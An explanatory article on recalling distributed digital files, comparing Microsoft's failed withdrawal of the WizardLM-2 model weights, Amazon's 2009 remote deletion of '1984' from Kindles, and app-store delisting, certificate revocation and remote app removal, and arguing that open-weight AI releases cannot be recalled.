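# Remote deletion on tethered platforms, and whether AI models can be kept recallable

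## What it takes to recall a digital file

Recalling a digital file means disabling or deleting copies that other people already hold. Most files cannot be recalled, because a publisher has no way to reach a song or a program once it is on a stranger's hard disk. Some companies keep control over the copies they distribute, and in 2009 Amazon used such control to erase George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindle e-readers. Microsoft had no such control in April 2024, when it tried to take back an AI model called WizardLM-2.

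WizardLM-2 was a family of large language models (systems that write text in answer to a request) from a Beijing-based group at Microsoft Research Asia. The group's announcement, preserved in Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, carries the date 15 April 2024, a Monday. Within hours Microsoft pulled the files from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and AI models. Android Authority reproduced the team's apology of 16 April: the researchers had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check on how readily a model produces abusive or harmful text. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarises reporting by The Information, Microsoft's rules require an internal Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before release. (The same summary puts the release on Tuesday, which was the day of the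 apology.)

The withdrawal came too late because several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on the same two sites, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported. One copy, posted on 16 April according to its file history on Hugging Face, was still there in July 2026, when the site showed 9,808 downloads for the preceding month. In June 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a page on a marketplace for access to AI models, still listed a price of $0.62 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

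The harm in this case was probably slight. The hosting company OctoAI, which offered the model to its customers and kept it up after the withdrawal, had a partner firm run the kind of toxicity test that had been missing. In OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, the model passed 98.33% of the prompts, compared with 89.46% for the model that Microsoft's team had started from. OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. But a dangerous model could have spread in the same way, and it would have been just as hard to recall.

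### Four acts that go by the name of removal

Microsoft delisted its model, although headlines said it had deleted it. It removed the model from the places where people could get new copies, and every existing copy stayed where it was. App stores do this routinely. Google explains in a help page for developers, archived in 2022, that when it removes an app from its store, people who have the app may receive a notice and can choose to keep it.

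Disabling goes further by leaving the copy on the device but stopping it from working, and the vendor can usually reverse this. Remote deletion erases the copy through a command sent over the network, so the vendor can reverse it only by supplying a new copy. Google says its malware scanner for Android phones, Play Protect, can either disable a harmful app until the user uninstalls it or remove the app automatically.

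A vendor can cut off access when the user depends on its servers. The legal scholar Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, gives two early examples. Google assigned a key to each developer who built a website on its maps and reserved the right to revoke the key at any time and for any reason. When Google closed its video store, it shut customers out of the videos they had bought, then offered limited refunds after an outcry.

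Anyone who runs a website can delist a file. Disabling a file, deleting it remotely and cutting off access to it are true recalls, because they end a use that has already begun. To do any of these, the vendor needs a connection that lasts after the sale.

### Tethered appliances and perfect enforcement

Zittrain writes about that lasting connection. An ordinary appliance, he points out, belongs to its buyer once it has left the shop. A toaster keeps the same function, and a musician who wants to re-record a track cannot take back the records already sold. The vendor of a tethered appliance can change it remotely long after the sale, and nobody else can easily change it. His examples were video recorders, game consoles and mobile phones. He contrasts them with "generative" machines, above all the PC, on which owners can install any software, whether they or a stranger wrote it. Services can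 be tethered in the same way, so the broader term *tethered platform* covers both devices and services.

A patent case shows how a recall would work on a tethered device. TiVo, which made video recorders, persuaded a Texas jury that the satellite-television company EchoStar had infringed its patents by supplying receivers with a built-in recorder. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the units customers already had. EchoStar could do this without visiting customers' homes, because the receivers periodically contacted the company for new software. It needed only to load its central server with an update that switched the recorder off, and each receiver would install the update at its next check-in. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and no recorders had been disabled.

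An American court had taken a different approach in 2001, in a dispute over a music player that the internet provider AOL had included in its software in breach of a settlement. The court ordered AOL to prevent users from completing an online session unless an update had removed the player from their software, so a customer could keep the player only by staying offline.

Zittrain calls this kind of control "perfect enforcement", where "perfect" means thorough. He describes three methods. In preemption, the designer builds in the limit beforehand, as with a recorder that will not play a film after its expiry date. A specific injunction changes a device already in use to deal with a circumstance its makers had not foreseen. In surveillance, the device reports what its owner does. A recall is a specific injunction, but it depends on the other two methods. The owner could block the update if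 no lock had been built in at the factory, and the vendor needs some report from the device to tell whether the copy is gone.

*(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, Calo's commentary on Zittrain's book, uses speeding to illustrate the difference between punishing an act and making it impossible. A traffic camera makes a speeding driver more likely to be penalized but leaves the driver able to speed, while a speed bump makes speeding difficult. Calo sees a third kind of intervention in Zittrain's court cases, where one party obtains an order that eliminates the offending practice altogether. A lawsuit against someone who keeps a forbidden file is like the traffic camera. It may deter people and may end in damages, but the file works until somebody deletes it. Similarly, the developer of a downloadable AI model can sue a user who breaks its terms of use, if it discovers the breach, but the model keeps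 running in the meantime.

Zittrain thought the shift towards tethered appliances was bad on balance, partly because governments could commandeer the tether. But the tether might not prove as powerful as he feared. David Post, a fellow law professor, objected that adding 500 million locked-down recorders to a world of 400 million open PCs takes nothing away from the PCs. Zittrain himself argued that perfect enforcement fails wherever generative alternatives are widely available. For example, when film studios and technology makers introduced a new copy-protection scheme for high-definition discs in 2007, instructions for disabling it on a PC circulated almost at once.

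He replied to Post that people might keep their PCs but do less and less on them, as programs moved to servers that somebody else controls. In his chapter he argues about where things were heading, and he doesn't measure how many devices a recall reaches. He was largely right about the move to servers, though, and the most capable AI models of 2026 mostly reach their users that way.

### Four conditions for a recall

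A complete recall has four requirements, and the lack of any one is enough to defeat it.

The vendor needs a connection to every copy of the file. It cannot reach a device that never goes online or a backup kept in a drawer.

The device that receives the deletion command must carry it out even if the owner objects. This rules out most general-purpose computers, because their owners can inspect the software, change it, or restore the deleted files from a backup.

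The content must be useless outside the platform. Vendors usually ensure this by encrypting the file and giving the key only to their own software. Otherwise, a user can move the file to another machine before the deletion command arrives. The user then has an outside copy, meaning a usable copy that no longer depends on the platform that issued it, and later commands will not reach it.

Finally, someone must have both the right and the willingness to order the recall. A vendor that is technically able to recall a file may have given up the right to do so in a license, or may fear its customers' anger more than the problem the recall would fix.

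EchoStar's recorders and the downloaded WizardLM-2 files stand at opposite ends on nearly all of this.

| Condition | EchoStar recorder in a customer's home | WizardLM-2 files on a downloader's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Channel to every copy | The box fetches its software from EchoStar | None |
| Device that carries out the command | Only the vendor can readily change the software | The owner decides what the computer does |
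| Useless outside the platform | The recording function is part of the box | The files run in widely available software |
| Someone entitled and willing | A court gave the order, then an appeal suspended it | Microsoft was willing, but the license let recipients copy and share |

The re-posted files carry the Apache 2.0 license, an open-source license that gives every recipient an irrevocable right to reproduce and distribute the work. If that license was valid for the release, the people who re-posted the model had the right to do so, and Microsoft would have had a poor case against them even if it had identified them all.

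### Counting the copies that survive

A short formula shows how these conditions combine. Suppose a vendor has issued N copies. Before the order goes out, users have already copied a share e of them out of the platform in usable form. Of the rest, which number (1 − e)N, a share m misses the command, perhaps because the device is offline or its owner has tampered with it. The number of copies left after the recall is then

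R = N[e + (1 − e)m].

For illustration, suppose there are 2,000 copies and 3% miss the command. If nobody has copied anything out, e is zero and R is 2,000 × 0.03, or 60. If e is 0.1%, two copies are outside, about 60 of the other 1,998 miss the command, and R is about 62.

The second recall's figures were almost as good as the first's, but the outcomes differ afterwards. Each of the 60 missed copies is confined to one device and cannot be duplicated, and many will be deleted when their devices next connect. The two outside copies can be duplicated without limit. If their number doubles every week, they will outnumber the 60 missed copies in the fifth week and the original 2,000 in the tenth. A vendor that improves its delivery system enough to reduce m from 3% to 1% cuts the missed copies from 60 to 20, but this has no effect on the two outside copies.

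Under delisting, no command goes out, so m is 100% and R equals N. With WizardLM-2, every downloaded copy was usable on its own from the start, so e was 100%. R again equaled N, and lowering m would not have reduced it.

*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written in the early 2000s by four Microsoft engineers (Biddle, England and colleagues), argues that in practice e never reaches zero for popular material. The paper assumes that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy, that users will copy what is possible and interesting to copy, and that fast connections link them. It follows that every protection system leaks, either because a few experts defeat it or because copies were circulating before anyone protected the item. These are assumptions, but the file-sharing networks of the time, which the paper goes through one by one,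 fit them well.

The risk that someone extracts a usable copy of a file rises with the number of people who hold it. If each of N holders independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 0.1%, that is about 86% for 2,000 holders and 2% for twenty. Real holders are not independent, because one published method of breaking the lock raises everyone's chance at once, so the true risk for a mass-market product is probably higher. Biddle and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to files distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and exclude military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold.

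### Model weights and why their release is irreversible

In 2024, Microsoft wanted a set of model weights back. Weights are the long list of numbers that mostly makes up a language model. Training adjusts these numbers until calculations combining them with a user's text produce useful replies. The largest WizardLM-2 model has 141 billion of them, which take up about 282 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. A third party later compressed them to about four bits each, and Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B-4bit* lists the result as fifteen files of about 5.35 gigabytes each, or about 80 gigabytes in total. These files can be copied like any others, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware without a connection to Microsoft or anyone else.

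A developer can also keep the weights and sell only the answers. Users send requests to a network address, called an endpoint, and the developer's machines do the computing and send back text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, sets out in order the steps between complete secrecy and complete openness. Some models are available only within the company. Others are available only inside a particular app, or through an endpoint that other programs can call. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the endpoint, which means training it further on their own examples. Models at all of these steps are commonly called closed.

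The next step is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, followed by releases that also include the training data and code. Most models the industry calls open source are only open-weight.

Whether a developer can recall a model depends on whether users fine-tune it through an endpoint or download its weights. With an endpoint, the developer has issued no copies of the weights, so it can end everyone's use by cutting off access. After an open-weight release, every download is a copy held by someone else.

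Bengio and colleagues therefore call open-weight releases irreversible, because there is no way to roll back all the existing copies. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which they acknowledge is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but determined ones can still find copies that others have stored or reposted. The operator of a closed model can fix a fault for all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that users adopt it. Users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning and share the altered model.

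Released copies of a model can't be recalled, but it may still be possible to influence how many people use them. A large model needs expensive machines, unlike a song, which plays on any phone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. But they also note that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards once and release the result, which others can then download and run without the team's skill.

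Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wrote that framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that itself releases model weights. The framework is just as definite that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of research aims, likewise describes risks that spread "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released".

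Zittrain remarked that people can release things more freely when recall is easy. Developers can't recall open weights, so Tse and colleagues want them to test, before release, what a skilled adversary could make of the model by retraining it. They also recommend releasing in stages, citing Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first examined that model in controlled settings, and wider access through an endpoint followed. Z.AI published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete, and until then it could still have cut off access.

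## How Amazon deleted 1984 from Kindles in 2009

By 2009 Amazon had most of what a recall requires. It sold e-books through its Kindle Store, sent them to the Kindle over Whispernet, a cellular link it controlled, and ran its own software on the device. Much of the evidence about how Amazon used that control comes from *Complaint* (Gawronski and Bruguier, 2009), which two customers filed against the company on 30 July. It is one side's account, but it quotes Amazon's emails with their dates and times.

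### From upload to deletion

Publishers could add books to the Kindle Store themselves through a self-service platform. A digital publisher called MobileReference offered Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* there, although it had no right to sell them in the United States. Antoine Bruguier, a Californian, bought *1984* for $3.20 on 25 April. Justin Gawronski, a high-school student in Michigan, paid $0.99 for it in early June, because a teacher had assigned the novel as summer homework. (They do not name the publisher in their complaint, and the different prices leave open whether they bought the same edition.)

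Amazon spokesman Drew Herdener said that the rights holder notified the company, which then removed the illegal copies from its own systems and from customers' devices and refunded the buyers (Italie, 2009, *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle*, Associated Press). He gave no date for the complaint, so how long Amazon took to act is unclear.

Bruguier's emails show the same events from a customer's side. At 3:17 p.m. on Thursday 16 July, Amazon confirmed a refund he had not requested. At 11:44 p.m. customer service wrote that it had found a problem with the book, which would disappear from his Kindle "upon the activation of the wireless". He replied on Friday that he liked the book and wanted to keep it, but customer service declined to do anything more. Amazon did not tell him until 10:37 that night that it had lacked the right to sell the book.

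Customer service instead told other customers that MobileReference's books were no longer for sale and that publishers can decide to pull their titles, which implied that the publisher had made the choice. Herdener said this was incorrect.

Amazon could have delisted 1984 without erasing the copies customers had already bought. In The Register's *Amazon Kindle doomed to repeat Big Brother moment*, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, suggested why it went further. American copyright law protects a website that takes down infringing material on request, even if the site doesn't pursue copies that people have already downloaded. But a judge might treat Amazon's store, network and device as a single system and deny it that protection. Goldman was fairly confident that Amazon had considered how it would explain to a judge why it hadn't erased copies it was able to erase. He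 was guessing at the company's motives, but if he was right, a vendor that builds the ability to recall copies may come to feel obliged to use it.

### What happened on the device

On 20 July, after reading about the deletions online, Gawronski switched on his Kindle. It opened at the page of *1984* where he had stopped, and within moments the whole book disappeared.

Gawronski's account and Amazon's wording about the wireless suggest that Amazon marked the title for removal on its servers. When he switched on his Kindle, it connected to Whispernet, and its software erased the file without asking him. The steps inside the device are an inference, but they match how the Kindle handled deliveries. According to Amazon's *More About Managing Items*, part of the device's user guide, a download that a customer requested while out of coverage arrived automatically once the Kindle was back in range.

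The deletion did not remove Gawronski's notes, which the Kindle kept in a separate file. But they were useless to him, because a note such as "remember this paragraph for your thesis" means nothing without the paragraph. Amazon probably also had a copy of the notes. According to its guide, when customers removed a purchased book, Amazon saved their annotations in case they wanted to download the book again. That would explain how the company could later offer to restore the book and notes together.

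Some copies of the book may have survived. Amazon deleted the book over the Kindle's wireless connection, so a device with its wireless off would have kept *1984* until the owner turned the wireless back on. Amazon also let customers download purchases to a computer and transfer them to the Kindle by USB cable, and its deletion command could not reach files on the computer. A reader with such a file could presumably have copied it back to the Kindle, although Amazon might have deleted it again the next time the device connected.

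Readers could also make a new copy. On 18 July the hobbyists' magazine Make (2009) published instructions for building a Kindle file of *1984* and copying it by cable into the device's documents folder. Such a file had never passed through the Kindle Store, so Amazon would have had no sale to reverse. All of these workarounds are inferred from how the system worked. Gawronski and Bruguier mention no reader who kept the deleted edition.

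The recall was small, involving fewer than 2,000 Kindles according to settlement documents cited in *Amazon settles suit over deleted Orwell books* (AFP, 2009). EFF, a digital-rights group, had at first written of hundreds of Kindle owners. The settlement figure is an upper limit for N in the formula for surviving copies, but it doesn't show how many readers had already copied the book elsewhere or how many Kindles missed the command.

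Amazon was also recalling only an unauthorized edition. The novel stayed in print, and by 30 July readers who had lost the cheap copy could buy the same text again from the Kindle Store for $9.99. The rights holder had no reason to object, since its complaint was about who was selling the book.

### The apology, the lawsuit and the settlement

Herdener immediately promised that Amazon would not remove books from customers' devices "in these circumstances" again. On 23 July Amazon's founder and chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologized. He called the company's solution to the problem "stupid, thoughtless, and painfully out of line with our principles" in a message that appears in Gizmodo's *Amazon Tries to Make Amends for Deletion of 1984 with Warm Words* (2009).

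Gawronski and Bruguier sued a week later. Their strongest evidence was Amazon's license, which gave buyers the right to keep "a permanent copy" of a purchased book and, they said, did not disclose that Amazon could delete books remotely. They accused Amazon of breaching that contract, violating a federal anti-hacking law by damaging their Kindles without authorization, and violating Washington State's consumer-protection law. They also claimed trespass (interfering with someone's goods) and conversion (treating someone's goods as one's own). They alleged that Amazon had reportedly deleted some Harry Potter and Ayn Rand books earlier that year.

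The plaintiffs argued that a refund was not enough. Gawronski had paid $0.99, and a replacement from the Kindle Store now cost ten times as much. They also argued that Amazon's ability to delete books remotely made a Kindle worth less, both to its owner and on the second-hand market.

No court ruled on any of this. Soon after receiving the complaint, Amazon offered the affected customers either a new copy of the book with their notes restored or $30 as a check or gift certificate. According to *Order of Dismissal* (Coughenour, 2009), the judge's ruling that closed the case, this offer led the plaintiffs to think the court was unlikely to allow a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected. They settled only for themselves. Amazon paid their lawyers $150,000, and the lead firm gave its share to charity. Coughenour dismissed the case on 7 October after finding that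 the settlement did not purport to bind anyone except the named parties. Other Kindle owners therefore probably could not have enforced it.

The term with the widest reach was a promise about future deletions, which TechFlash's *Amazon settles lawsuit over deleted Kindle copy of '1984'* reproduces. Amazon agreed not to delete or modify works remotely on devices bought and used in the United States, with these exceptions:

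- the user consents;
- the user asks for a refund or fails to pay;
- a court or regulator orders the change;
- the change is reasonably necessary to protect the consumer, the device or its network, for example from harmful code inside a book.

The promise does not cover applications, software or other code on a Kindle, according to a further clause quoted in eWeek's *Amazon Settles Kindle Suit, but Will Other Issues Follow?* (2009). The clause also excludes transient content such as blogs, and anything the publisher intends to replace with newer versions.

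Under these terms, Amazon could not repeat the deletion of *1984* merely because a rights holder complained, but it could if the rights holder first obtained a court order. The settlement restricted Amazon's use of the deletion mechanism but did not remove it. Gawronski and Bruguier had quoted the journalist Farhad Manjoo, who wanted Amazon to give up the technical ability to delete books so that no government could force it to do so. Under the settlement's exception for court and regulatory orders, a government could still force a deletion.

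### Van Tassel's claim of a complete recall

Van Tassel's *Remote Deletion Technology, License Agreements, and the Distribution of Copyrighted Works* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2011) treated the episode as the start of an unprecedented power. Van Tassel writes in the abstract that whoever controls the device can achieve "instantaneous, inexpensive, and complete recall" of copies already distributed.

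He compares the deletion with two attempts to recall printed books. In 2007 Cambridge University Press settled a British libel suit over *Alms for Jihad* by agreeing to destroy its unsold copies and ask libraries worldwide to withdraw theirs. The American Library Association responded that libraries owned their copies and had no legal duty to comply. In 2010 the US Department of Defense arranged to buy and destroy the whole first printing, about 10,000 copies, of *Operation Dark Heart*, an intelligence officer's memoir. Several dozen had already gone to media outlets, and surviving copies reportedly sold for hundreds or even a few thousand dollars each.

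Amazon's recall was far easier than either of these, but the evidence from 2009 only partly supports Van Tassel's description. Deletion was almost instant once a Kindle connected, but the whole recall took longer. Gawronski still had his copy four days after Amazon refunded Bruguier, and a Kindle that stayed offline could have kept the book indefinitely.

Van Tassel reasons that removing the book cost Amazon essentially nothing, and that the refunds were no true loss because Amazon should never have made the sales. He describes the settlement later in the article but does not count it as a cost. The lawyers' $150,000, spread over fewer than 2,000 Kindles, comes to more than $75 for each one, for a book that had sold for as little as 99 cents. The $30 payments and replacement copies were additional costs. Most of this expense arose because customers had not knowingly agreed to deletion, so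 a company with a clearer license might pay much less.

His claim that no copies of the edition remained on any device has the least support. He infers it from Amazon's control over the Kindle and cites no count of the devices that carried out the deletion. The claim would have been false for as long as even one Kindle with the edition stayed switched off. Deleting the edition from every Kindle would still have left any files that readers had saved on their computers.

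Van Tassel argues that Amazon's recall, perfect or not, was lawful only if Amazon had licensed the books and still owned every copy. Otherwise, in his view, it destroyed its customers' property. Courts can order an infringer to surrender illegal copies, but he cites a 2006 ruling that American copyright law does not let courts seize them from innocent purchasers. Some courts have ordered infringers to make reasonable efforts to get copies back from their customers. Under the 2006 ruling, though, a court could not have taken the books directly from readers, as Amazon did.

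Courts have used two methods to tell a license from a sale. In the first, they look mainly at the agreement's wording, and check whether the seller calls it a license, significantly restricts the transfer of copies, and imposes notable limits on their use. Amazon did all three, so Van Tassel thinks its agreement would probably have counted as a license, despite the phrase about a permanent copy. In the second method, courts look at the economic substance, particularly whether the buyer may keep the copy indefinitely and whether the seller can take it back. Remote deletion lets the seller take it back, so building that power strengthens the seller's case that it never sold the book, provided it does not also promise a permanent copy.

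Van Tassel finds this result odd and proposes that courts instead enforce a deletion clause only if the public has an adequate way to own permanent copies of the same work. *1984* would easily meet this test because so many printed copies exist. If a new novel were available only as a Kindle book, federal copyright law would override the clause. He fears that without such a rule, a publisher could wait until a copyright was about to expire, delete every old copy, and release a revised version under a new copyright.

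The test would be awkward to apply, as he partly concedes. Courts would have to decide how many permanent copies, and at what price, are adequate, and Amazon might stop accepting self-published books that have no printed edition. The test also permits a recall only if the work would remain available elsewhere. That is acceptable when a shop has sold the wrong edition of a novel, but it would defeat the purpose of recalling a file whose contents are dangerous.

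### The end of computer downloads in 2025

For years after the settlement, customers who distrusted Amazon's promise could still keep copies of their books where Amazon could not delete them. According to a February 2025 report in The Verge, a customer opened the list of purchased books on Amazon's website, chose "Download & transfer via USB", selected a registered Kindle, and downloaded the book to a computer. The feature dated from when Kindles had no Wi-Fi, and it served people who could not use Whispernet.

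On 26 February 2025, Amazon removed the option to download Kindle books and transfer them by USB (Hougen, *Amazon Removes Option to Download & Transfer Via USB for Kindle Books*). Customers can still send their purchases to a Kindle over Wi-Fi. Hougen notes that only a minority had been using the download, but that it had always been the best way to put books bought from Amazon on another company's e-reader.

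It was also useful to pirates. Amazon protects many of its books with DRM (digital rights management), which is encryption and software that let people use a file only on the seller's terms. According to Android Authority's *Amazon is taking away a Kindle tool that pirates loved* (2025), the format of the downloaded files let people strip the DRM, and Amazon may have wanted to prevent this. The newest Kindles had already lost the option by then.

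Whatever Amazon's motive, the change makes a future recall more thorough. Customers can no longer download backups to a computer, and people who want DRM-free copies have lost a convenient source of files to unlock. This should lower e in the formula, the share of copies that users have already taken off the platform. It does not change m, because a Kindle with its wireless switched off still misses the command. Amazon also still cannot delete the files that customers downloaded to their computers before the deadline.

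## How app stores delist, disable and remove software

Amazon's settlement over *1984* restricted the deletion of books but left the company free to delete software. Vendors have more reason to want the power to delete software than books, because a malicious app can steal data or take over a device. Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, can delist an unwanted app so that nobody else downloads it. Apple can also stop installed copies of some apps from starting by revoking their signing certificate. Both companies have built the means to erase an app from customers' phones.

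### Delisting: TikTok in January 2025

Apple and Google removed the video app TikTok from their American stores on the night of 18 January 2025, just before a law took effect that banned the app while the Chinese company ByteDance owned it. According to an Apple support page that iClarified reproduces, the app would stay on any phone that already had it, but users could no longer update it or buy anything inside it. If they deleted it or moved to a new phone, they couldn't get it back. The same applied to ByteDance's other apps, including the video editor CapCut.

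TikTok stopped working on American phones that night anyway, because the company had made its own app "temporarily unavailable", according to MacRumors' *Apple Removes TikTok From App Store on iPhones and iPads* (2025). The delisting had not disabled installed copies, but they are of little use without TikTok's servers, which supply the videos. MacRumors (2025) reported that the service came back the next day and people who had kept the app could use it again, although Apple had not yet relisted it.

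TikTok's own shutdown, unlike Apple's delisting, was therefore a true recall while it lasted. An app that needs no server, such as a calculator, would have kept working throughout.

Delisting slowly reduces the number of working copies. If, for example, a third of users replaced their phones each year and lost the delisted app when they did, about 30% of the copies would be left after three years. Those copies would have gone three years without security fixes, so a delisting meant to protect users can leave the people who keep the app worse off.

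### Code signing and Facebook's certificate

Apple can stop some apps from starting because an iPhone runs only signed code. To sign an app, a developer needs a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The developer's software condenses the app's code into a short string of characters and uses the private key to turn that string into a signature. The phone then uses the public key to check the signature against the code. The check fails if anyone has altered the code since it was signed.

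The signature proves that the holder of a certain key approved the code, but it doesn't identify the holder. The phone identifies the developer through a certificate, a signed statement from an authority that a public key belongs to a particular developer. Apple is the authority for the iPhone, and it verifies each developer's real-world identity before issuing a certificate. According to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*, all code on the device, including code from outside the App Store, must carry a signature made with an Apple-issued certificate.

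Apple reserves the right to revoke, or invalidate, a certificate "at any time at its sole discretion". The effect depends on the kind of certificate, according to Apple's *Certificates overview*. If Apple revokes an App Store certificate, the developer can't use it to upload anything new, but apps already in the store are normally unaffected. If Apple revokes a certificate for in-house apps, which a company makes for its own staff and distributes outside the store, nobody can run any app signed with that certificate.

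On 30 January 2019, Apple revoked Facebook's in-house certificate, which was only for distributing apps within the company. Since 2016, Facebook had been paying teenagers and adults $20 a month to install Facebook Research, an app that collected sensitive data from their phones. Apple had already banned an earlier Facebook app that gathered data, so Facebook bypassed the App Store and signed the new one with its in-house certificate, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shut Down All of Facebook's Internal Apps When Revoking Enterprise Certificate* (2019). Apple called this a clear breach of their agreement.

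Facebook had used the same certificate to sign the apps its employees used at work. TidBITS's *Apple Shuts Down Facebook’s Internal Apps Due to Flagrant Policy Violations* (2019) reported that the apps for planning transport, testing unreleased software and ordering lunch all stopped working. In a memo quoted by MobileSyrup (2019), a Facebook vice president told staff to download the public versions of the company's apps instead. The revocation did not affect those because they came through the App Store.

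Apple soon restored the certificate, though Facebook said it was still getting its internal apps running again. Apple could not disable the Android version of Facebook Research, which remained available.

Revocation depends on the phone checking with Apple, unlike the command that Amazon sent to Kindles. When someone first opens an in-house app, the phone must confirm with Apple that the app may run. If the user installed the app by hand, the phone must also reverify the developer's certificate periodically, and when it can't, it may show a warning that the verification will soon expire, according to Apple's *Install custom enterprise apps on iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. In 2014 a phone stored Apple's response for three to seven days and checked again only after the response had expired and the phone had restarted, so an app could keep running for a week or more after its certificate was revoked.

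This handles offline devices better than Amazon's method did. An iPhone that stays offline can't renew its verification, and Apple's warning implies that the app will eventually stop working. In the formula for surviving copies, m (the share of copies that miss the command) should therefore fall towards zero as the verifications expire.

### Erasing apps from phones

In August 2008, a month after the App Store opened, Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, confirmed to the *Wall Street Journal* that the company already had a kill switch that could remove malicious programs from customers' iPhones. He hoped never to use it, but said "we would be irresponsible not to have a lever like that to pull".

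Nearly two weeks earlier, the researcher Jonathan Zdziarski had found a file in the iPhone's software that linked to a blank blacklist on Apple's website, according to iTnews' *Jobs admits to iPhone blacklist*. NZ Herald cautioned that it was unclear whether this was the switch Jobs meant. Zdziarski's find was known as the "Core Location blacklist", after the iPhone's location software, so Apple may have intended it only to stop an app from learning where the phone was.

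In *The iPhone kill switch*, Zittrain (2008) saw a kill switch as only one part of a vendor's control over any tethered appliance.

How Apple's switch worked remained unclear. Google's is better documented because Google apparently first used it on the apps of Jon Oberheide, a security researcher who then wrote about it. Oberheide had put two free apps in Android Market, the store that later became Google Play. One posed as a preview of a new *Twilight* film but regularly contacted his server for new code and ran whatever it received. He wanted to show that an attacker could spread a harmless-looking app widely, wait for someone to discover a flaw in Android, and exploit it before the phone companies sent out a fix. His own code did no harm, and the *Twilight* app was downloaded only about 200 times in its first day.

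When the press reported on Oberheide's demonstration in June 2010, Google asked him to withdraw the apps, and he agreed. Later that day, notifications on his phone showed that Google had also removed the installed copies. *Remote Kill and Install on Google Android* (Oberheide, 2010) explains how the removal worked.

Every Android phone kept a connection open to Google's servers, over Wi-Fi or the mobile network. A background program called GTalkService maintained it by sending regular signals and reconnecting whenever the phone changed networks. Google could therefore send a phone a message without waiting for the phone to check in. To delete an app, Google sent the phone a message called REMOVE_ASSET. The Android Market client, the program people used to access the store, then uninstalled the app.

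Ordinary installations worked the same way. When a user tapped "Install", Google's servers sent the phone a message called INSTALL_ASSET, and the phone then downloaded and installed the app. Google could therefore also install software the user had not requested. This worried Oberheide more than the deletions did, because an attacker who could tamper with a phone's connection might be able to forge the message and install a malicious app. Someone who broke into Google's servers could install malicious apps on a great many phones.

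Google presented remote removal as a tool for emergencies, but used it on Oberheide's apps even though they were not malicious and most users had already uninstalled them. Rich Cannings, who led Android security at Google, acknowledged both facts in *Exercising Our Remote Application Removal Feature* (2010) and wrote that the company had removed the remaining copies "to complete the cleanup".

### DroidDream and the limits of deletion

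Google faced a real emergency less than nine months later, when it learned on the evening of 1 March 2011 that apps in Android Market contained malware, later known as DroidDream. Android Police had identified 21 of them, all from one developer, and estimated at least 50,000 downloads. *Google to throw the kill switch on malicious apps* (Weintraub, 2011) reported that a security firm then found about 30 more. SC Media's *Google remotely killing Android malware* reported a final count of more than 50 apps on about 260,000 devices. The device count came from press reports, and Google declined to give its own.

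DroidDream exploited known flaws in Android to gain root access, which means control of the whole device. Android normally confines each app to its own area and to the permissions the user has granted. With root access, the malware could bypass those limits, collect data and install more programs.

Google delisted the apps within minutes of learning about them. By Saturday it was erasing them from customers' phones, according to *An Update on Android Market Security* (Cannings, 2011). Malware with root access can change other parts of the system, and those changes remain after the app is erased. Google therefore also used its power to install software remotely, which had worried Oberheide, to send affected phones a repair program called Android Market Security Tool March 2011. The program undid the exploit without any action by the owner.

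Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos pointed out that the tool removed the malware but did not fix the flaws that had let it in. Google had already fixed them in Android 2.2.2, but mobile carriers and phone makers decided when their customers received that version. Weintraub wrote that almost no Android devices had those fixes.

Remote commands to the phones also could not recover data that had already been taken. Google believed the attackers had collected only identification codes and the version of Android on each device, but conceded that they could have taken more.

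Weintraub noted that users could avoid a remote removal only by staying out of range of a data connection. More capable malware might have used root access to disable the store client that carries out deletions. Google reported no such interference from DroidDream.

### Apps from outside the store

Google had these powers over apps from its store. Android also lets people sideload apps, which means installing them from a website, a rival store or a file from a friend. Google can't delist these apps because it never listed them. It also couldn't revoke a certificate as Apple does, because Android developers sign their apps with keys they generate themselves, without an authority to vouch for them. The deletion messages that Oberheide described went to the store client, which managed apps from the store. Apple had more control, because even an app from outside its store, such as Facebook Research,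 needed a certificate from Apple.

Google's malware scanner, Play Protect, closed part of this gap because it also acts against harmful apps from outside the store. It comes on certified devices, which ship with Google's services. According to a count by F-Droid, a catalog of open-source apps, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (cited in The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026). But Play Protect can act only once Google has recognized an app as harmful, and owners can switch it off.

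Google is adding a check before installation. Google (2025) announced in August that every app installed on a certified device would eventually have to come from a verified developer. Developers must register their apps and give Google their legal name, address, email address and phone number, and sometimes a copy of a government identity document. When a user tries to install an app, a program on the phone looks up the registration.

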